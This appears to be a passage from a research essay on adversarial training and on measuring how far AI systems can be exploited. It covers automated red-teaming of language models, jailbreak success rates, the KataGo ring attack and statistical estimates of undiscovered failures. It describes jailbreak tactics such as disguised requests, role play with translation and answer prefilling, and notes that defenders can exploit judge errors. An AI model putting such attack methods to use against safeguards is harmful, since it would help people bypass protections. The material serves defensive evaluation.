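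Cadet and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simple security game. An attacker and a defender compete for control of a resource, such as a server, and neither finds out immediately when the other has taken it. Defenders trained against a population earned an average reward of 31 against the attackers used in training, compared with 23 for defenders trained by repeatedly responding to the opponent. The gap was wider, at 32 to 14, against a kind of attack left out of training. The attackers were simple hand-written programs that could only wait, check the resource or seize it, so the result shows that training against a population can work, but not how well it would work with language.

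### Policy-space response oracles

The best-known general method is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. An "oracle" here is any procedure that finds a good response to a given opponent. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Space Response Oracles*, describe a loop that works as follows for an attacker and a defender:

1. Start each side with a small set of strategies, perhaps one each.
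2. Try every attack on every defence and record the success rates in a table.
3. Compute the equilibrium for that table, which gives each side a mix of its current strategies.
4. Train a new attacker against the defender's mix and a new defender against the attacker's mix. The opponents stay fixed while each one learns.
5. Add the new strategies to the table and repeat until neither side finds an improvement or the budget runs out.

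The table below gives success rates for an invented example. Attack C and defence 3 don't exist at the start.

| Attack | Against defence 1 | Against defence 2 | Against defence 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10% | 80% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 20% | 65% |
| C | 90% | 30% | 40% |

If the defender always used defence 1, the attacker would choose B and succeed 70% of the time. If it always used defence 2, the attacker would choose A and succeed 80% of the time. The defender does better by picking between them at random with equal probability, because A and B then both succeed 45% of the time. Any other mix would raise the success rate of one of the attacks above 45%.

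The program now trains a new attacker against this equal mix and finds attack C, which succeeds 60% of the time. The defender can recover part of the loss by changing its mix. If it uses defence 1 with probability q, A succeeds at a rate of 0.8 − 0.7q and C at a rate of 0.3 + 0.6q. Both rates are 53% when q is about 0.38, and the defender can't do better than that without a new defence.

C does better than B against both defences, so the attacker stops using B and now uses A 46% of the time and C 54%. Suppose the program trains a new defender against that mix and finds defence 3, against which A and C each succeed 40% of the time. If the program had deleted B to save space, the defender would switch entirely to defence 3 and expect to lose 40% of the time, but it would lose 65% of the time to anyone who used B. With B still in the table, the defender's best mix uses all three defences, and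 each attack succeeds about 48% of the time.

These are success rates for a single attempt, so mixing defences is most useful where attackers get few tries.

PSRO's results depend heavily on step 4. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that in a game with finitely many strategies, the loop eventually reaches an equilibrium if training has some chance of finding an improvement whenever one exists. In the worst case, it must first add every strategy in the game. In the example, the defender's 45% looked final until training found C. If training had missed C, the run would have stopped at 45%, and the developer would have had no sign that a 60% attack existed. The survey quotes a suitably cautious reading of such a result, that "with these resources, we did not refute" that it is an equilibrium.

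A new attacker can also learn too narrowly. If the current equilibrium gives a defence no weight, the attacker never trains against it, although that defence may matter again later, as B did on the other side. Lanctot and colleagues addressed this by guaranteeing every strategy in the table a minimum share of the training.

### AlphaStar's league

The largest demonstration of population training comes from StarCraft II, a war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. Its strategies can beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind trained its program AlphaStar in a league of 12 learning agents. As the agents learned, DeepMind added frozen copies of them to the league, which had nearly 900 players after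 44 days.

The agents had three roles. The last column shows when each kind of agent returns to its starting point, a model trained to imitate human players, as described in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024).

| Role | Trains against | Failures it should expose | Starts again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main agent (3) | Itself and past players, especially those that beat it | Strategies it has forgotten how to handle | Never |
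| Main exploiter (3) | Current main agents only | Flaws in the newest main agents | Each time a copy joins the league |
| League exploiter (6) | All past players | Weaknesses that the whole league shares | Sometimes, when a copy joins |

An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. DeepMind compares it to a friend who practises one strategy to expose another player's flaws and doesn't mind losing to everyone else. Restarting an exploiter's training also helps it find a new strategy, because it can no longer rely on the last one that worked.

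Developers could give automated attackers similar roles. One attacker, like a main exploiter, would target only the newest release and restart from its original model after each success. Another, like a league exploiter, would look for attacks that work on every release so far. Such an attack would be especially informative because it would point to something the developer's safety training had never covered.

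Vinyals and colleagues tested the roles in a smaller version of the league. With main agents alone, the best program had an Elo rating (the scale used for chess players) of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A 284-point lead corresponds to winning about 84% of games. A measure of how well the whole league withstood exploitation rose from 6% to 35% and then 62%.

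They also tested whether training only against the latest version causes forgetting. Doing so produced a rating of 1,519, close to the 1,540 from mixing in past opponents. But the program's win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixture. The rating barely reflected this weakness because it is an average. A developer who tracks only the average attack success rate could similarly miss an old attack that has started working again.

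*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* later reported that exploiters trained to pursue particular goals were much better at finding weaknesses than AlphaStar's, whose only goal was to win. This fits the experience with language models, where attackers given separate goals produced more varied attacks.

The finished AlphaStar played people online and won 61 of 90 games, which placed it above 99.8% of ranked players. But it used an anonymous account, so its opponents couldn't study it beforehand or knowingly play it again. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how far people could exploit the program by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player whom DeepMind quotes, said he could still spot some of its weaknesses. A strategic adversary would have a large advantage over AlphaStar's online opponents because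 it could choose a target and study that target for weeks.

### The Red Teaming Game

Ma and colleagues applied PSRO to conversations between language models and called the result the Red Teaming Game. Each side starts with one 3-billion-parameter model. In every iteration, a new attacker and a new defender are each trained against a mix of all the opposing models so far. Each conversation has three rounds. The first attack comes from a collection of human-written prompts, and the attacker writes the other two. A judge model scores how harmful each reply is.

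To keep the attackers from all learning the same thing, the team added a bonus for being different. In simplified form, each new attacker π maximises

U(π) + τ · Σᵢ Σⱼ D(ζᵢ, ζⱼ)

Here U(π) is the attacker's expected score against the defenders' mix. Each ζ is a list of numbers summarising the meaning of what one attacker writes, D is the distance between two such lists, and the sum covers every pair in the population, including the new attacker. The number τ sets the size of the bonus. The team's proof that training approaches an equilibrium requires the bonus to shrink to zero over time.

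This bonus rewards an attacker for differing from the other attackers, so an attacker could still earn it by writing much the same thing every time, provided the others wrote something else. Like other measures based on embeddings, it can also count a change of topic as a change of strategy. The attackers did differ in topic. Hate speech was the main category for 4% of one attacker's prompts and 47% of another's.

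Over 15 iterations, exploitability fell from 6.2 to about 0.8. Ma and colleagues define exploitability as the total that both sides could gain by switching to their best responses, so zero would mean an equilibrium. But they could count only the responses that their training had found. Bighashdel and colleagues explain that approximate best responses give only a lower bound on exploitability, so the true figure could be much higher than 0.8.

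The experiment also produced a clear case of the rock-paper-scissors problem, in which models trained against one fixed opponent learned to beat it but lost to opponents from the population. On the judge's scale, scores above zero mean harmful replies. A defender trained against one fixed attacker held it to an average of −9.65, but an attacker from the population scored +7.43 against the same defender. An attacker trained against one fixed defender scored +10.02 against it and −6.90 against a defender from the population.

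The population's attackers also did better against models they had not trained against, although this advantage took time to appear. Against OpenChat 3.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the attacker from the twelfth iteration succeeded with 56% of its third-round messages, compared with 19% for an attacker trained against one fixed defender. Against Mistral 7B, the same two attackers succeeded with 28% and 10%. The attacker from the fifth iteration succeeded with only 9% against Mistral 7B, so a developer who stopped the run at that point could have concluded that the population made no difference.

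### Self-RedTeam and MAGIC

Training a population of opponents takes a lot of computation, and two more recent systems don't use one. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. Training took about two to four hours on four GPUs.

The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and rewrites it, using reasoning that the defender can't see. It tries to make harmful requests look innocent and harmless ones look suspicious. The attacker wins if the defender gives a harmful reply or refuses a harmless request, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. The training program then updates the model that plays both roles.

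Self-RedTeam's attacks stayed more varied than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. When GPT‑4o sorted the attacks into 35 known tactics, the fixed-defender attacker used a single tactic 86.3% of the time, while no tactic made up more than 30% of Self-RedTeam's attacks. Self-RedTeam's range was still narrow, equivalent to using 4.6 of the 35 tactics equally often, compared with 1.9 for the other attacker.

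In Tava's experiments, by contrast, a learning defender only delayed the narrowing. The difference may come from how quickly the defender changes. Tava's defender changed only a little with each update, whereas Self-RedTeam's two roles share one set of parameters and learn at every step, so an attack that works is likely to stop working sooner in Self-RedTeam. The two studies also used different models and measures of diversity, so this explanation is only a guess.

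Wen, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *MAGIC* that sharing one set of parameters between attacker and defender creates a conflict, because the two roles pull the parameters in opposite directions. They instead train a separate attacker and defender in turns, freezing each while the other learns. Each side therefore trains against only the latest version of its opponent, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycle, with no stored opponents to stop it from forgetting how to handle earlier ones.

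Wen and colleagues checked whether training was cycling through the same strategies by matching attackers and defenders from different stages. They report that it became increasingly hard for the attacker to improve and that the contest gradually stabilized. This is some evidence against cycling, although it covers only attacks that this one attacker discovered.

The table shows how the three systems differ. OpenAI's GPT‑Red falls somewhere in between, since it trained against many defenders.

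| System | Attackers | Defenders | Each side trains against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red Teaming Game | A growing population | A growing population | A mix of all opponents so far |
| Self-RedTeam | One, the same model as the defender | One | The current opponent |
| MAGIC | One separate model | One separate model | The latest opponent, frozen |

Wen and colleagues also trained a defender against an attacker that never changed, which helps show what the learning attacker contributed to MAGIC. On one set of disguised harmful requests, this defender failed 12.7% of the time, while the full system's defender failed 19.8% of the time. But the full system's defender answered 94.5% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 81.2% for the other defender, and it followed ordinary instructions better. In this comparison, the learning attacker reduced needless refusals but not harmful replies.

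### A proof of safety at equilibrium

Both recent papers include a theorem that seems to offer much more than a good test result: at equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every possible prompt. In Liu and colleagues' version, the judge gives −1 to an unsafe reply, 0 to a plain refusal and up to 1 to a reply that is both safe and useful. The defender wants a high score and the attacker a low one. The proof is short:

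1. Suppose that at equilibrium the defender gives an unsafe reply to some prompt.
2. An attacker could send that prompt every time, which would hold the defender's score to −1.
3. At equilibrium the attacker is already doing as well as it can, so the defender's score must already be −1.
4. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything.
5. The defender is therefore not playing a best response, which contradicts the assumption of an equilibrium.

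The argument assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to the same prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. Wen and colleagues point out that the theorem therefore guarantees safety only on average. Suppose the defender scores 0 on the attacker's usual prompts, because refusal is the best reply to them. To another prompt, the defender gives a useful reply worth 0.5 nine times in ten and an unsafe reply worth −1 one time in ten. Its average score there is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.35, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt, and the equilibrium stands. Yet a person who sent the prompt ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one unsafe reply.

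Wen and colleagues close this gap with a stricter equilibrium, called subgame-perfect, which requires the defender to give its best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. The defender then gives unsafe replies zero probability, because refusing would be better. This version is correct, but its conclusion follows almost entirely from the assumption that the defender replies as well as possible to every prompt, and the proof doesn't need an attacker.

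Neither theorem provides a way to reach the equilibrium. Step 2 of the first proof needs an attacker that can find the worst of all possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of 20 tokens. Training samples a tiny fraction of them and relies on the defender to handle the rest similarly. If the attacker never finds a dangerous prompt, the defender gets no signal to change its reply to that prompt, and the training results look the same as they would at a true equilibrium.

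Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium generally intractable for large language models, and Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training will reach one. Liu and colleagues also added rewards for following a format and for preserving the intent of the original request, which fall outside the zero-sum game. They treat these as limits on what each player may do, so the theorem covers only attackers that respect them. In both versions, "safe" means safe according to the judge, and the defender can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

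The trained models are still far from the theorem's ideal. After Self-RedTeam training, the automated attacker PAIR succeeded 11% to 19% of the time against three models of different sizes, about half its earlier rate. X‑Teaming, an automated attacker that plans a conversation over several messages, succeeded 62% to 80% of the time. In Wen and colleagues' own test, at least one of X‑Teaming's ten attack plans worked on 85.4% of harmful requests after MAGIC training, down from 94.9%. These are small, older models, and much larger ones may do better. But the theorem applies to small models too, so the results show how far from an equilibrium training can stop.

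### Whether the population contains what people bring

The attackers in Ma and colleagues' population all start from the same 3-billion-parameter model and are fine-tuned on the same collections of attacks. The paper presents each one as a stand-in for a human expert with a different background, but they have far more in common than a group of such experts would.

AlphaStar's results show how much human data can matter. In the smaller tests, it reached a rating of only 149 without any human data, compared with 1,540 when it started from human games and received rewards for continuing to explore human strategies. DeepMind writes that even a strong league would have had almost no chance of developing successful strategies without such prior knowledge.

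A language model has an advantage here because it was trained on a large amount of human writing, probably including discussions of jailbreaks. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, show how useful that background can be. They ran PSRO on a 1,000-round version of rock-paper-scissors, long enough for players to spot patterns in each other's moves, and tested the resulting strategies against 43 programs, most of which people had written for competitions. Strategies produced by ordinary reinforcement learning lost by an average of 109 points, and by 423 against their toughest opponent. When a language model wrote the strategies as code, the version with the best overall score won by an average of 160 points and lost by only 38 to its toughest opponent.

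In the first result, the population trained by reinforcement learning did worse against outside opponents than random play, which would have broken even on average. Other populations could fail the same way. The second result suggests that a language model can supply many human ideas from the start. But people have discussed rock-paper-scissors programs for decades, whereas a person attacking a company's AI agent may know something that nobody has published.

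MAGIC's attacker also depends on the examples it starts with. Before the contest begins, it learns from examples of 20 ways to rewrite a harmful request, because the untrained model often refused to write attacks. During training it produced combinations that weren't in the examples, such as role play with translation. Wen and colleagues consider these combinations new strategies, though the individual techniques were familiar. They also acknowledge that the attacker's exploration is highly sensitive to the initial examples and to the model's ability.

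There is some evidence that a population of attackers can go beyond its fine-tuning examples. Ma and colleagues noticed their attackers beginning the harmful answer on the target's behalf and adding strings of odd characters. Other researchers had already described both methods, but neither was in the fine-tuning data. Both may have appeared in the model's original training data. The team found them by looking through the attacks, so we don't know how many other known methods the population missed.

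In the published evaluations of the three systems, no human attacks the trained defender and adapts to its replies. The closest substitute is a test that only replays jailbreaks people had already shared online. Self-RedTeam training reduced the success rate of these jailbreaks against Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 24%, and MAGIC reduced it from 52% to 5%. The two results aren't directly comparable, partly because the teams used different judges. MAGIC's judge was also the model that supplied its training rewards.

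Ma and colleagues go further and write that their attackers surpass human red teamers, because the attacker's second and third messages succeeded more often than the human-written first ones. But the people who wrote those first messages never saw the defender, while the attacker had trained for the contest and could read the defender's replies. The comparison shows the value of adapting to a target, which people can also do.

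A better test would borrow an idea from AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues trained some opponents to follow particular human strategies, kept them out of the league, and used them to check whether the main agents were improving. Testers of language models could likewise hold back several kinds of human attack. To make sure these attacks weren't in the model's training data, they could choose methods that people invented after that data ended. If the population rediscovered most of the attacks, that would be good evidence for the reach premise. If it didn't, the testers could still check whether the defender had learned to resist the attacks.

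People can also add attacks to the population directly. PSRO doesn't require a machine to find the new strategy in step 4, so attack C in the worked example could have come from a contest entrant or a bug report. Once it was in the table, the program would work out a new mix of defences, train a new defender against the expanded set of attacks, and test every later release against attack C.

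## Measuring how far a system can be beaten

Population training stops when neither side finds an improvement, even if a much better attack exists. A developer would like to know how badly the finished system does against the best possible attacker. No one can measure this directly for a language model, but testers can estimate parts of it.

### Average loss, worst-case loss and exploitability

Let L(d, a) be the average loss that defence d suffers from attack a. The loss might be a success rate or an amount of money. A test that tries many attacks usually reports an average of these losses. The worst-case loss is the largest of them, over every attack an adversary could make:

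W(d) = max over a of L(d, a)

Even the best defence may lose something. Its loss is the smallest worst-case loss that any defence d′ can achieve:

V = min over d′ of W(d′)

Exploitability is the difference:

E(d) = W(d) − V

Exploitability measures how much of the worst-case loss a better defence would avoid. In the earlier game with attacks A, B and C, an equal mix of the first two defences lost 60% of the time to C while the best mix lost 53%, so the equal mix had an exploitability of seven percentage points. Adding defence 3 lowered the best possible loss to 48%, which raised the equal mix's exploitability to 12 points, although its worst-case loss hadn't changed.

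Not all researchers define exploitability this way. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as performance against the worst-case opponent, without subtracting V, while Ma and colleagues define it as the sum of what both sides could gain.

An average can improve a lot while the worst case stays the same. OpenAI reports that GPT‑6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about hacking, up from 59% for GPT‑5.6 Sol. But if any of the remaining 8.5% used a method that works on almost any request, an adversary who knows that method will nearly always succeed.

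### What a single attacker can establish

Suppose the best attack that a real attacker finds is â. W(d) is the maximum loss over all attacks, so L(d, â) can't exceed it and gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. If â succeeds 40% of the time, the worst-case loss is at least 40%, but if it never succeeds, the lower bound is zero, which the tester already knew.

In a small game, a computer can check every possible attack. When a game is too large for that, researchers can train an attacker against a fixed opponent and treat the result as an approximate best response. Timbers and colleagues did this by combining search and reinforcement learning. Their estimates converged to the exact answer in small games. The method also learned to exploit strong programs in large games, where there was no exact answer to compare the estimates with.

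Exploitability is harder to estimate than worst-case loss because V is usually unknown too. If only successful attacks count as losses, a chatbot that refuses everything loses nothing, so V is zero and exploitability equals worst-case loss. But a useful chatbot also has to answer harmless requests, so needless refusals must count as losses too, and no one knows how low the combined loss can go.

A defence with a known cost can put a lower bound on a system's exploitability, even if no one knows what the best defence is. Suppose a shop could have staff handle all refund requests for an extra $50 a day, and no one could fool the staff. The best defence would then cost the shop at most $50 a day. If an attacker takes $400 a day from the shop's AI assistant, the assistant's exploitability is at least $350 a day.

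### The KataGo attacks

The clearest measured case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public when researchers attacked it, combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

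Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers against fixed copies of KataGo as follows:

1. The attacker starts with random parameters and plays against a frozen KataGo. It can ask KataGo's network to evaluate any position, but it can't see the network's parameters.
2. When the attacker looks ahead, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
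3. The training program learns only from the attacker's moves, so the attacker learns to beat KataGo rather than to imitate it.
4. Once the attacker wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo, and eventually one that searches further ahead.

The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. The researchers then added a rule against early passing, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired program.

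If testing had stopped there, the recorded success rate would have been zero. The researchers then changed only the attacker, training a new one that won all 1,048 games against the same repaired program without search.

The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Even at ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took 2,223 days of GPU time, about 14% of what KataGo's training used.

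Go is also a rare case where V is known. If each player takes Black half the time, neither has an advantage, so an optimal player loses at most half its games. Under that condition, a program that loses 97.3% of its games has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points.

The attacker is weak at Go in general and loses to human amateurs. But one of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying records of its games, then used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo program online more than 90% of the time. The expert even won after giving the program a nine-stone head start.

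People were also better than the automated attacker at using the attack against other programs. Without further training, the attacker won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Human players have since used the same idea to beat both programs and several others.

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it, yet Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. The automated attacker found what people had missed in years of use, and people then did more with it than the attacker could.

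### Attacks on the repaired versions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the attacker won none of its 50 games against a new version at 32 visits. After another 1,155 days of GPU time, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of 400 games against the same version at 4,096 visits.

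*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design caused the weakness. Newly trained attackers beat all of them, although some attacks worked only when the target searched less.

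| Target | Attacker | Target's visits | Attacker's wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Outside attacker, ring attack | 512 | 81% |
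| KataGo after nine rounds | Outside attacker, ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers used less computation than it took to train their targets. The one that won 91% of its games used 6% as much, the one that won 81% used less than 5%, and the last attacker from the nine rounds used 26%.

After the nine rounds, KataGo with even a little search nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, so it would have passed any test that only replayed old attacks. Such tests are still worth running, and OpenAI runs them alongside new red teaming in its work on Astra, but KataGo shows that a system can pass them and still lose to a slight variation.

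A weak attacker can make a system look more robust than it is. Three of the eight intermediate versions looked fairly robust because the attackers trained against them won relatively few games. The last attacker later beat all three, even when those versions searched far ahead. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the three were no more robust than the final version, and that the attackers trained against them had got stuck in training.

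The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. The outside attacker needed slightly more than four times as much computation to keep winning when its target searched four times as far. But over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them, so the bottleneck was finding the next attack.

### What carries over to language models

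Tseng and colleagues chose Go because robustness should have been easy to achieve there. Go programs play far better than people, choose from at most a few hundred moves each turn, and train by playing against an opponent. The researchers argue that if robustness is hard even in Go, it will probably be harder in open-ended uses of AI. An attacker can give a language model almost any text, so the range of possible attacks is far larger.

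The Go results may not carry over to commercial models. The Go attackers could play as many games as they liked against a frozen copy, whereas the operator of a commercial model can block accounts, add filters and change the model during an attack. These defences protect against outsiders who must experiment on the live system, but they help less if someone can practise on a public model and transfer the attack.

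The percentages from the Go results don't carry over to language models. Few criminals could afford 14% of the computation used to train a leading language model, but they don't need that much, since experts have broken such models within hours. Success is also easier to measure in Go, where each game has a clear winner, than in language models, where many tests depend on a judge that makes mistakes.

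Evidence from any single attacker is weak for language models too. KataGo's average strength didn't show how it would do in the worst case, and neither did its record against old attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore measure robustness partly by the resources an attack requires, such as the computation needed to train a winning attacker. Testers of language models can also estimate these resources, even when they can't find the best attack.

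### Success as the budget grows

One way to measure how far a system can be beaten is to run several attackers separately and record how many scenarios each has broken at every budget, in queries, computation or money. Each run starts again from the original model, without access to what the others found. The resulting curves show how many scenarios an adversary with a given budget could expect to break, if they search about as well as the attackers do.

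Extrapolating a curve past its last measurement requires the stronger assumption that the attackers would keep making progress in the same way. A flat curve could mean that the target has no more weaknesses or that the attacker can't find the ones that remain, as seems to have happened with Nasr and colleagues' search attacker after 100 to 200 queries. The outside attacker that won 4% of games against KataGo had also stopped improving, but a different attacker won 42% against the same target when that target searched 16 times as far. A rising curve can also mislead. Successes in the prompt-injection arena grew steadily with the number of attempts, but many of them may have exploited weaknesses that had already been found.

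Several runs can help explain a flat curve. Suppose five attackers each break 20 of 40 scenarios and then stop. If they all break the same 20, either the other scenarios are much harder or the attackers share a blind spot. If each breaks a random 20, the five together will break about 39, so each curve went flat only because that attacker got stuck. The report should show each run and the combined total, because the average is 20 in both cases.

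### Time to a first general break

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a range of harmful requests. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts needed ten minutes to find one in the first system and more than seven hours in the second, about 40 times as long. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

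More recent reports also give times in hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. The Decoder gives the same figure for a universal jailbreak of GPT‑5.5 that worked on every harmful hacking request OpenAI supplied. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card, reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of GPT‑5.6's pre-release testing, some within hours.

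These times depend on the kind of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, contrasts five hours for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. A developer that quotes only the longer time would mislead readers about how long a criminal seeking other harmful content would need.

Break times also depend on what is already public. The ten-minute break used a known weakness, while the seven-hour one required the experts to develop a new method. Once someone publishes such a method, the next attacker needs only enough time to copy it.

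The time to a single break is weak evidence about the typical time. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour, one break after seven hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average time anywhere from about two hours to about 280. Testers could narrow this range by having several teams attack the system independently.

The first break also comes sooner when more people attack. Under the same assumption, if the average is seven hours and 100 people attack independently, the first of them will succeed after about four minutes. Real attackers need longer than that to learn how the system works, but the first to succeed will still do so much sooner than a typical attacker.

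Seven hours of expert work is also cheap. At $200 an hour it would cost $1,400, which a criminal who expects a large ransom would pay. But that figure excludes the cost of tools. The Star describes the institute's team using an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one system until it complied, so the seven hours are the time spent by a skilled person using an automated attacker.

If no one breaks the system, the hours spent trying can still put an upper bound on the rate of breaks. If the chance of success per hour is constant, T hours without a break imply, at 95% confidence, a rate of no more than about 3/T. After 3,000 hours, the rate would be at most one break per 1,000 hours of similar effort. But testers have to count the hours accurately. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic study of defences against universal jailbreaks, estimated its total from activity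 logs and a survey, and warns that participants may have overstated their time. If testers had worked only half of a reported 3,000 hours, the bound would be one break per 500 hours.

### Forecasting rarer failures

Some attacks fail in a test but succeed when enough people try them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict this from a smaller sample. The method estimates, for each query, the probability p that the target gives a harmful reply. A query that failed once may have a p of zero or of one in a thousand, and repeated sampling can tell the two apart.

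They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. In their model, for large n,

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

where C and k are constants that they fit to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose the top one in 100 queries succeeds with probability 10^−6, and the top one in 1,000 with probability 10^−4. Using ten times as many queries has shrunk the exponent by a third, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be about −2.7 for the top one in 10,000 and −1.8 for the top one in 100,000. The best of 100,000 queries would then succeed about 1.7% of the time, although an ordinary test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have produced no failures.

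The team tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the riskiest of up to 90,000 was to produce harmful text. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method's forecasts were too low 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, because that takes much less work than reading many replies. In a smaller and more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the riskiest query would succeed on more than half of attempts.

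The forecasts can also help a tester decide how to spend a budget. When the choice was between a cheap attacker model that could write many queries and an expensive one that could write fewer but better ones, the forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the difference was large.

The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same source. A strategic adversary breaks this assumption by studying the target and writing different queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and describe the attackers they modelled as non-adaptive. So their method can forecast what the same attacker would find with up to 1,000 times more queries, but not what a person with a new idea would find.

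They also point out that an optimiser searching directly for failures may find ones too rare to occur in normal use, or miss common ones because it is searching in the wrong place. When the concern is a strategic adversary, only the second problem is serious, since a failure that almost never occurs by accident may be easy to cause on purpose.

### Capture-recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later catching another sample. If few fish in the second sample have marks, the lake probably holds many more. Testers could do the same with two separate searches for failures, one by a machine and one by people.

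Suppose the machine finds 60 failures, the people find 40, and 12 are on both lists. The machine found 12 of the people's 40, or 30%. If those 40 are typical of all failures, the machine found 30% of the total, so the total is

N = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The two searches together found 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different failures, which leaves an estimated 112 that no one has seen.

The overlap is small enough for chance to affect the estimate noticeably. Eight shared failures would give an estimate of 300, and 16 would give 150. Either count could plausibly occur by chance if the true total were 200.

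Correlation between the searches is a bigger problem. The formula assumes that people are no more likely to have found a failure if the machine found it too, but some failures are easy for everyone to find. The table shows a system with 400 failures, 40 of them easy. Within each row, the two searches are independent.

| Kind of failure | Number | Machine finds | People find | Expected on both lists |
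| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 40 | 24 | 16 | 9.6 |
| Hard | 360 | 36 | 24 | 2.4 |
| All | 400 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The totals are the same as before, so the estimate is still 200 failures, 112 of them unseen. But 312 are actually unseen. Independent searches would have had six failures in common. The easy failures doubled that overlap to 12, which halved the estimated total. Any failures that neither side could ever find would put the estimate even further below the true number.

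The estimate can instead be too high if the two searches are deliberately kept apart, for example because the testers tell people to try only what the machine hasn't. If that reduced the overlap to three, the estimate would rise to 800. To avoid skewing the estimate, neither side should see the other's results until both have finished.

The estimate also depends on what testers count as the same failure. If they treat every wording as a different failure, the lists will hardly overlap and the estimate will be enormous. The lists will overlap almost completely if testers use only a few broad categories, and it will seem that nothing is left to find. It would be more useful to count two attacks as one failure when the same repair stops both, though testers would have to make the repairs to check.

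Software engineers already use related ideas. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) cites a capture-recapture model for predicting software defects. But no published study seems to have applied the two-search method to attacks on AI systems. Zhang and colleagues' comparison of experts with automated attackers came close, but the formula needs the automated attackers' total, which their paper doesn't give.

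The most similar method in AI testing estimates the chance of meeting a new kind of failure rather than the number of failures left. Good–Turing estimation, a statistical method from the 1950s, estimates this chance from the failures that have appeared exactly once. If 1,000 sessions have produced five such failures, the chance that the next session reveals a new kind of failure is about 5 in 1,000. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that stays valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing when it looks low enough.

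Their bound describes ordinary use. It assumes that test sessions are drawn at random from the tasks users will bring, or from another source whose differences from those tasks the tester can correct for. A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary sessions barely affects the bound, but an adversary who knows how to cause it can do so every time.

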